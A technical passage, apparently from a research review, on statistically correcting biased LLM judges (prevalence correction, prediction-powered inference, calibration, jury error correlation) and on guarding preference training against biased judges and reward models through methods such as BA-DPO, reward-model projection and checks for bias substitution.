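Suppose Mistral labels 75.2% of 10,000 new tweets as hateful, and people label a random sample of 200 others, of which 86 are hateful. An ordinary 95% interval around 75.2% extends less than one percentage point either way and misses the true share by more than 30 points. The corrected estimate is 43%, plus or minus 16 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the small human sample, and dividing by H − F, which is only 0.345, almost triples it.

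The 200 human labels alone would have given 43% plus or minus 7 points, so using Mistral in this way is worse than ignoring it. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge is better than the human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on positive and negative items has to be more than 85% accurate, even in the most favorable case, where half the items are positive. None of the seven judges they compared with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

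### Prediction-powered inference

The prevalence correction uses the human labels only to estimate error rates. It ignores the fact that 43% of a random sample turned out to be hateful. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from that figure and uses the judge to adjust it:

v = y + λ(p_all − p_sample)

Here y is the share of the human-labeled sample that people called hateful, p_sample is the share of that sample that the judge flags, and p_all is the share it flags among the other items. Suppose Mistral flags 77% of the 200 tweets in the sample but only 75% of the other 10,000. The sample is probably slightly more hateful than the rest, so the estimate should come down a little. The original PPI sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, uses the value that makes the estimate most precise, which is near 0 for a poor judge. For Mistral the best value is about 0.44, so the estimate falls from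 43% to 42.1%.

The table compares the methods on this example, for Mistral and for a hypothetical judge with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

| 95% interval around the estimate, in percentage points | Mistral | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Prevalence correction | ±16.1 | ±5.3 |
| PPI | ±7.1 | ±4.5 |
| PPI++ | ±6.3 | ±4.2 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI always has a smaller variance than the prevalence correction in large samples if the human-labeled items are a random sample of the whole set. It also shows that, for yes/no labels, no method that assumes only this can do better than PPI++.

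Without a random sample, the prevalence correction can be more accurate than PPI. Suppose a team reuses Kotte's labeled tweets, 43% of them hateful, to correct Zephyr's verdicts on a new set in which 10% are hateful. Zephyr's errors cancelled out in the old tweets, so there is no average error for PPI to remove, and the estimate stays at 28%. The prevalence correction gives the correct 10%, because it needs only the hit rate and false-alarm rate to be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

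### When error rates differ between groups

Error rates often differ between sets of items, for example when the new texts are longer or come from another model, and a new version of the judge can change them too. The correction then magnifies the difference. If Mistral's false-alarm rate on new tweets were 0.654 instead of 0.604, the corrected estimate would be 51% instead of 43%, so an error of 5 points in the rate would become an error of 8 points in the estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, which requires more human labels.

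Correcting scores is especially risky when comparing two models. If a researcher corrects both models' scores with the same error rates, their order stays the same and the gap between them is divided by J, the judge's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a case in which this made the error larger. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. A shared correction widened Gemma's deficit from 12.7 points to 33, with an interval that excluded zero.

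Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate human labels correctly identified Gemma as the winner but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. The study recommends measuring J for each model before sharing a correction. Finding no significant difference in J is not enough to justify sharing, because the shared correction still put Qwen clearly ahead on mathematics questions, where J did not differ significantly and the models were virtually tied.

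### High agreement does not certify a judge

Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then analyze all its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, using groups of equal true quality, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time. On rating scales such as 1 to 5, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect, and fell to the expected rate only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes/no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk, but false findings still occurred about 37% of the time at a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81.

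A likely reason is that these measures mostly reflect how noisy a judge is, while false findings come from the judge favoring one group. The same slight favoritism is more likely to reach statistical significance when the judge is less noisy. The exact rates depend on the biases Arawjo built into the simulation.

The same problem occurs with real essays. Arawjo had six models from six providers score 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, agreement with people was 0.66, a level conventionally called "substantial". The panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but those of trained raters, who had scored every essay, did not (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and slightly underrated those on another. After a PPI correction based on the 120 sampled essays, the difference was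 no longer significant (p = 0.31). In 300 repetitions with different samples, the corrected difference was significant 5% of the time.

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies PPI to nine common significance tests. It also estimates how many human labels the judge is worth:

effective number of labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

where m is the number of items that people labeled, N is the total number of items and ρ is the correlation between the judge and people. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the human labels count for about 1.5 times their number, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. Mistral's ρ² on hate speech is about 0.16, so its 10,000 verdicts make 200 human labels count as 236. Arawjo also advises having at least 30 human labels per group, and using different items to refine the judge's prompt. If a researcher has adjusted the prompt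 to fit the labeled items, the judge's errors on them will look smaller than they are elsewhere.

### Correcting single verdicts

None of these methods changes any individual label. A moderation team that corrects Zephyr's total still won't know which hateful tweets it missed. If the judge gives probabilities, the team can adjust them with

new log-odds = old log-odds / T + s

and choose the temperature T and the shift s that best fit a set of human labels. These two numbers can undo two of the changes that preference fine-tuning may cause. If training added 1 to the log-odds of every item, an s of −1 removes it. If training multiplied the log-odds by 2.5, a T of 2.5 reverses that. Temperature scaling adjusts only T, so it repairs overconfidence but changes no verdict at a cut-off of 0.5.

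Once the probabilities are accurate, the team can choose the cut-off based on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a violation is four times as bad as a false alarm, the team should flag every post whose probability of being a violation is above 0.2. Neither T nor s changes the order of the items.

There is good evidence that preference fine-tuning causes the kind of overconfidence that temperature scaling repairs. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared checkpoints from four open training recipes (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3). Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose between SFT and the preference stage in all four, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. After Moon fitted a temperature to each checkpoint, the calibration error of the two stages differed by at most 0.015. The preference data come from only two lineages,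 so the four recipes are not independent cases.

A correction can also use more than the judge's score. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, trained regression models to predict human scores from a judge's score and its written explanation. This consistently improved on the original judges on four datasets without any fine-tuning of the judge. Because the explanation differs between items with the same score, this method can reorder them, as T and s cannot. (Jain and colleagues used a regression to correct for lenient judges of programming feedback, and changing the score range is another option for bunched scores.)

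### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A simpler approach would be to tell the model how sure it has to be before it answers. Moon tested this on factual questions, with a scoring rule in the prompt that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for abstaining. A model that follows the rule answers only when its chance of being right exceeds t, so raising t should not make it abstain less often.

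In the 12 checkpoints, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, abstention instead fell by 5.5 percentage points when t rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a t of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 points. Abstention was already too high to rise much, but in four other models that abstained 38–66% of the time, the same change in t added at most 3.4 points. Even when Moon told the checkpoints the probability that their answer was correct, whether they abstained depended little on how that probability compared with t.

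Asking an open model to flag a post only when it is 90% sure may therefore change how often it flags posts without making it apply a 90% threshold. Moon did not test graders, and larger models may do better. In an earlier study that Moon cites, four frontier models abstained more as the required confidence t rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by never answering.

Software can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each checkpoint whether its own answer was correct, used labeled questions to adjust the resulting probability, and kept only answers whose adjusted probability was above the threshold, t. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a t of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The adjustment did not always work on other data. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the system answered too often at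 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by never answering.

### Juries that make the same mistakes

If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 94% of the time. But real judges' errors are far from independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled several verdicts from each model on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges. The correlation between a model's errors was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models.

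Yang and colleagues predict a jury's accuracy with a formula that lets the chance of a correct vote vary between items. The more correlated the judges' errors, the closer that chance is to 0 or 1 on each item, so additional votes mostly repeat the first. With a correlation of 0.7, the formula predicts an accuracy of 81% for the five judges, instead of the 94% expected if their errors were independent. Its predictions were within 2 points of the measured accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 to 9 points.

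However, their main example is a poor test of juries because the judge, Qwen3 1.7B, is usually wrong, and voting shouldn't help such a judge. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, but five independent votes would have lowered it to 43%.

Juries drawn from different model families also did worse than they would have if their models' errors were independent. In Arawjo's panel of models from six providers, averaging the scores left a bias between topics large enough to produce a false finding, so mixing families may not be enough.

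### What a judge's own output cannot reveal

Mistral labeled 75% of the tweets as hateful. It may have labeled every tweet correctly, or it may be too strict and fewer of the tweets are hateful. No number of additional labels from Mistral could show which is true. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for judges that compare two answers.

Suppose the log-odds that a judge prefers answer i to answer j are

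(qᵢ − qⱼ) + b(xᵢ − xⱼ) + k

where q is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, b is the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, and k is its preference for the answer shown first. Now add 1 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract 1 from b. Every predicted verdict stays exactly the same, so the comparisons can't show whether the judge overrates elaborate answers or elaborate answers are better. In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues confirmed that the data contained no information about b, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The preference for the first position is different, because showing the same pair in both orders reveals k.

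Statistical software will still estimate b if the researcher supplies a prior assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to style. The "corrected" ranking is then only as reliable as that assumption.

One solution is to write each answer in a terse and an elaborate version with the same content. Both versions have the same q, so the judge's preference between them, averaged over both orders, measures b directly. This works only if the elaboration adds nothing of value. The other is to check the correction against a few trusted comparisons and use it only if it agrees with them at least as well as the raw verdicts do. In tests on 60 sets of answers, no harmful correction passed this check when there were 10 or more trusted comparisons. Many useful corrections failed it too, with only 34% passing with 10 comparisons and 59% with 40.

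### When correction makes a ranking worse

Xu and colleagues' correction worked well when they wrote the answers so that elaboration was unrelated to quality. The task was to find the five best answers out of 30. For five cheaper judges, including GPT-4o mini, the correction raised the share they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. Most of the frontier judges found all five without it.

On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, so correcting for length removed credit for real quality. The share of the best summaries found fell from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, the equivalent share fell from 58% to 52%, although GPT-4 supplied the reference rankings there and may be biased toward detail. In simulations, the correction did harm once the correlation between quality and style passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending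 on the setup.

A correction based on too few human labels can also damage a ranking. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often a judge preferred their answers, estimating the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot from 10% of the human votes. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the data and counted how often the ranking exactly matched the one from human votes.

| Judge | Human votes used for correction | Exact match, raw verdicts | Exact match, corrected |
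|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the chatbots well, so the correction mostly added noise when it used 10% of the votes. The correction helped when it used 40%, but the raw ranking also became less reliable because fewer comparisons were left to rank the chatbots.

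## How can the training itself be protected from a biased judge?

To protect a model from a biased judge, developers have to change the loss function, the reward model, the judge or the labels before the model trains on the judge's verdicts. Correcting the judge's totals afterward does not fix the model. Several of these interventions target a bias that the developer can name, and the main risk is that suppressing one bias strengthens another. Restarting each round from the original model and clamping the judge's probabilities, both described earlier, also limit the damage.

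### A bias term in the loss

DPO treats every vote as evidence of quality. If most annotators like long answers, the model learns that length is good. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, gave the annotators' bias its own term so that the model doesn't have to absorb it. For each pair of answers, ordinary DPO minimizes −log σ(u), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and

u = β log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

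Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) minimizes

−log σ(u + θₖD)

D is 1 if only the preferred answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected answer has it, and 0 otherwise. Training estimates θₖ, annotator k's bias toward the attribute, along with the model.

A vote's influence on the model is proportional to σ(−u − θₖD). At the start of training u is 0, so every vote has an influence of 0.5 under ordinary DPO. With the θₖD term, if an annotator's θ for long answers is 1, a vote for the longer answer has an influence of 0.27 and a vote for the shorter one has 0.73. Votes between answers of similar length still have an influence of 0.5.

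To test this, Ferrara and colleagues signed each answer with a first name associated with a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators voted based on quality plus a planted bias, which on average favored women's names and Black names. The table gives the probability of such names appearing in a signature.

| | Before | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, women's names | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
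| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Black names | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, women's names | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Black names | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift. It did worst on Black names in the small model, probably because a third of the annotators had the opposite racial bias, so their votes partly cancelled out the others' and the estimated bias was too low.

The result is weaker in the text the model writes. At ordinary sampling settings, which favor the most likely names, 79% of the small model's signatures had Black names before preference training. The share rose to 100% after DPO and 91% after BA-DPO, so by this measure BA-DPO removed less than half of the increase. The test was also easier for BA-DPO because the simulated annotators voted by the formula it assumes.

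Real votes are a harder test because nobody knows how much of the added length should be removed, since a longer answer is sometimes better. On MultiPref, a dataset with votes from 227 people, DPO made answers 96 tokens longer in the small model and 68 tokens longer in the large one, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Ferrara and colleagues also checked how well each trained model's preferences predicted new votes. The small DPO model was 12.6 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed clearly in length than on other pairs, which suggests it had learned the annotators' taste for length. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 2 points or less. An older method with a fixed penalty on length removed 77–89% of the added tokens but overcorrected, and its models came to prefer the shorter answer.

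### What the votes leave open

BA-DPO has the same limitation that Xu and colleagues found for judges and elaborate answers. It predicts exactly the same votes if the reward for the attribute is higher and every annotator's bias, θ, is correspondingly lower. We can therefore use the votes to estimate how much more biased one annotator is than another, but not how biased they all are.

In BA-DPO, the training procedure determines whether θ or the model learns the preference that annotators share. The model starts as the reference model with every θ at zero, and the shared part of θ learns fast enough to absorb most of that preference before the model does. When Ferrara and colleagues gave each of the 227 annotators a separate θ with no shared part, the method removed only 17% of the added length. Even when BA-DPO works, the trained model keeps whatever bias the reference model had.

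Developers can instead choose a target. To move the probability of an attribute from p to t, the reward for it has to change by

c = β[log(t/(1 − t)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

For the Llama model after DPO, p is 0.967, so a target of 0.5 requires c = −0.34 when β is 0.1. Ferrara and colleagues tried this on the small DPO model, using its own answers with swapped signatures and no annotators. The calculated change lowered the probability of women's names only from 0.96 to 0.74 within 1,000 steps, but a larger change lowered it to about 0.50. This option suits names better than length, for which no fair value exists. Votes from a few annotators known to be unbiased would also determine the right level, though the study didn't test that.

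All these votes came from people or a simulation. With AI feedback, comparing several judges would likewise reveal only how their biases differ. It would miss any bias they all share, and judges often share a preference for longer answers.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

When training uses a separate reward model, developers can edit that model directly. A reward model computes its score from its internal state after the last layer, h. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for the part of h that carries a bias. For length, they averaged h over long correct answers to school mathematics problems and over short correct answers, took the difference, and scaled it to a length of 1. They then replaced h with

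h − α(p · h)p

where p is the scaled difference. With α at 1, this removes everything that h contains in the direction p, without any retraining.

Of five reward models tested, the oldest favored long answers, but several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had trained them on data selected to prevent a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Projection reduced the bias both for and against long answers.

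When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Projection also reduced this drop in all five models, and in three of them it weakened a preference for answers in certain positions.

The bias toward agreeing with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then scored agreement with the user higher 24–63% of the time. Projection couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Each reward model also favored the writing style of some language models over others, which Fein and colleagues consider too closely tied to content for such a simple fix.

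The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The right α varies between reward models. One set of projections was meant to make a reward model prefer "confidence: high" only on correct answers. In Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, an α of 1 raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, while an α of 1.5 reduced it to 0.01. In AllenAI's Llama model, an α of 0.5 helped and 1 did harm. Choosing α therefore requires testing it on questions with known answers.

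### Better probabilities from the judge

Since post-training often damages calibration, a base model might make a better judge. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, asked Qwen3-4B-Base to answer open-ended prompts and predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give its answers, from 0 to 9, for five attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. Their measure of agreement is

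(1 − average error/9)²

With a few examples in the prompt, the base model reached 0.50–0.70 on three benchmarks, or an average error of roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points. That is better than random guessing, but so would be the results of a judge that always guessed a typical score.

Alternating two kinds of training improved the predictions. In each cycle, a short round of reinforcement learning rewarded both good answers and accurate predictions. Then the model learned GPT-5.4's actual scores for those answers, with the loss applied only to the score tokens so that this step didn't directly train the answers. After 15 cycles on the same 160 prompts, agreement on another set, HelpSteer2, had risen from 0.63 to 0.73. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.68 with about 5,000 prompts. The model's predictions also moved closer to the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which were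 not used in training.

The study measures "calibration" as agreement with another model and uses no human scores. If GPT-5.4 overrates long answers, a perfectly trained predictor will too. The method is an inexpensive way to get graded scores from a small model, but it does not protect against a bias the judges share. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Liu (2026), in *Calibrating the Evaluator*, used a judge's probabilities to limit the effect of its weak preferences on an agent. The agent chooses among 11 strategies for answering, each with a weight. In every round, the judge compares an answer written with the chosen strategy to one written with a fixed strategy. Normally, a win multiplies the strategy's weight by 1.08 and a loss multiplies it by 0.96, so a strategy gains weight if it wins more than about a third of the time. In the new version, the judge states the probability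 c that the strategy's answer is better, and the weight changes by

0.08 × (2c − 1)

A judge that is 55% sure then adds only 0.008, while one that is certain adds 0.08.

Liu measured how much training on one kind of task distorted the weights the agent later learned on another, where zero would mean no distortion.

| | Text tasks first | Visual tasks first |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0.92 | 1.58 |
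| Win or loss only, with equal steps up and down | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.74 | 0.81 |

(The "visual" tasks were descriptions in words.)

Using stated probabilities reduced the distortion by 20% in one direction and 49% in the other. But for agents that did visual tasks first, most of the improvement came from using equal steps for wins and losses. The new rule also adds to the weights, while the old one multiplied them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's confidence.

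The evidence is thin. Liu ran only five seeds, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the judge was GLM5.2 or GPT-4o and whether the reduction was 20–49% or 23–31%. Considerable distortion also remained. Filtering by the judge's probabilities can remove its weak preferences but not its confident biases.

### Weighting labels by confidence

The same idea works for DPO labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on human comparisons, used it to label other pairs, and multiplied each pair's loss by

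weight = 2 × (σ(m) − 0.5)

where m is the small model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. A pair that the labeler considers a toss-up has a weight of 0, and one on which it is 90% sure has a weight of 0.8.

In one set of tests, OPT-125M was trained on 30% of the human labels and then used to label data for training OPT-13B. A separate reward model scored the trained model's answers above those of the SFT model 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.9% without weights and 58.4% with human labels on the same pairs. In another test, a model trained with only 20% of the human labels scored 70.3%, against 69.7% for one trained on all of them. That 0.6-point difference is too small to mean much, since Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

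They describe the weight as a well-calibrated measure of confidence but didn't test the effect of distorted confidence. If the labeler is overconfident by the factor of 2.5 from Anthropic's temperature correction, a true probability of 60% becomes 73% and one of 90% becomes 99.6%. Under the formula, the weights then change from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.47 and 0.99, so the clearer case counts about twice as much as the close one instead of four times as much. With more overconfidence, all the weights move toward 1 and the method toward ordinary DPO.

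A biased labeler causes a worse problem. Suppose it adds 1 to the log-odds of the longer answer in every pair.

| True log-odds that the longer answer is better | Unbiased label and weight | Biased label and weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Shorter, 0.76 | Shorter, 0.46 |
| −1 | Shorter, 0.46 | None, 0 |
| 0 | None, 0 | Longer, 0.46 |
| +1 | Longer, 0.46 | Longer, 0.76 |
| +2 | Longer, 0.76 | Longer, 0.91 |

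If a labeler is biased toward length, confidence weighting removes or gives less weight to the examples that would teach the model to prefer a good short answer, and gives more weight to those that favor length. It therefore suits a labeler whose errors are mostly random. BA-DPO instead gives less influence to votes that agree with the bias. Afzali and colleagues' labelers had at least learned to score answers directly from human comparisons, unlike a general assistant used as a labeler.

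### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from the reward often redirects training toward another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a public reward model, with and without a length penalty, using four seeds per setting.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
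| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked. Agreement with users didn't change significantly either. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. It is less clear whether all of the damage counts as substitution, because shorter answers also leave a model less room to work out a fact.

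A simple case shows how substitution can happen. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations and following a bell curve. Removing length from the reward changes the trained model's average confidence by −r/β and its average quality by −s/β, where r and s are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the starting model's answers. If longer answers are less confident (r = −0.2) and slightly better (s = 0.1), then at β = 1 average confidence rises by 0.2 and average quality falls by 0.1.

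The outcome depends on r and s in the answers of the model being trained, but most benchmarks test a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't show whether a correction will work. They construct four starting models for which the same reward model, correction and test data give identical results. After training, the correction succeeds in one, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts the bias and lowers quality in a third, and only lowers quality in the fourth. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't distinguish the four cases. Measuring quality and all the unwanted features in the trained models' answers does distinguish them, though this follows almost directly from how the paper defines the cases.

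The researchers also retested two published corrections on five reward models by having each model choose the best of many candidate answers. The first correction estimates the usual relation between length and reward and subtracts it. It reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But a reward model always chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those answers, the four newer models favored shorter ones on AlpacaEval after the correction. For three of them, this new bias was larger than the original one. The second correction was the projection by Fein and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study. It improved the chosen answers with four reward models and made them worse with the fifth.

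BA-DPO has the same problem. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the gender bias to the small model, the probability of Black names stayed at 0.99, and BA-DPO removed just 28% of the gender shift. They also saw substitution with the older length penalty, which at its published strength shortened answers to 138 tokens but raised the rate of Markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO.

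None of the 30 published works on bias correction that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend four checks:

- Use the corrected reward in a short training run, or to choose among many candidate answers, and compare the results with those from the uncorrected reward.
- Measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers, whichever bias the correction targets.
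- Report how the correction changes the overall scale of the reward, because halving every reward has the same effect on training as doubling β.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

Passing these checks rules out substitution only among the features measured.

### What each method requires

Methods that target a specific bias need little human labeling. The others rely on the judge's confidence or on another judge's scores, so they can't remove a bias that also affects that confidence or those scores.

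| Method | Gold labels | Access to weights | Named bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-DPO | Not required, but a few unbiased votes could settle the shared level | Model in training | Yes, and software must be able to detect it in the text |
| Projection | Example pairs that differ in the bias, and known answers to choose α | Reward model | Yes |
| Score prediction by a base model | None, but it needs another judge's scores | Base model | No |
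| Stated probabilities in an agent's feedback | None | None | No |
| Confidence-weighted labels | 20–30% of the comparisons in the main tests | Labeler and model in training | No |

For every row, the checks for substitution also require a developer to produce new answers with the corrected method and measure their quality. For open-ended tasks, the developer has to either have people score some of those answers or trust another judge.
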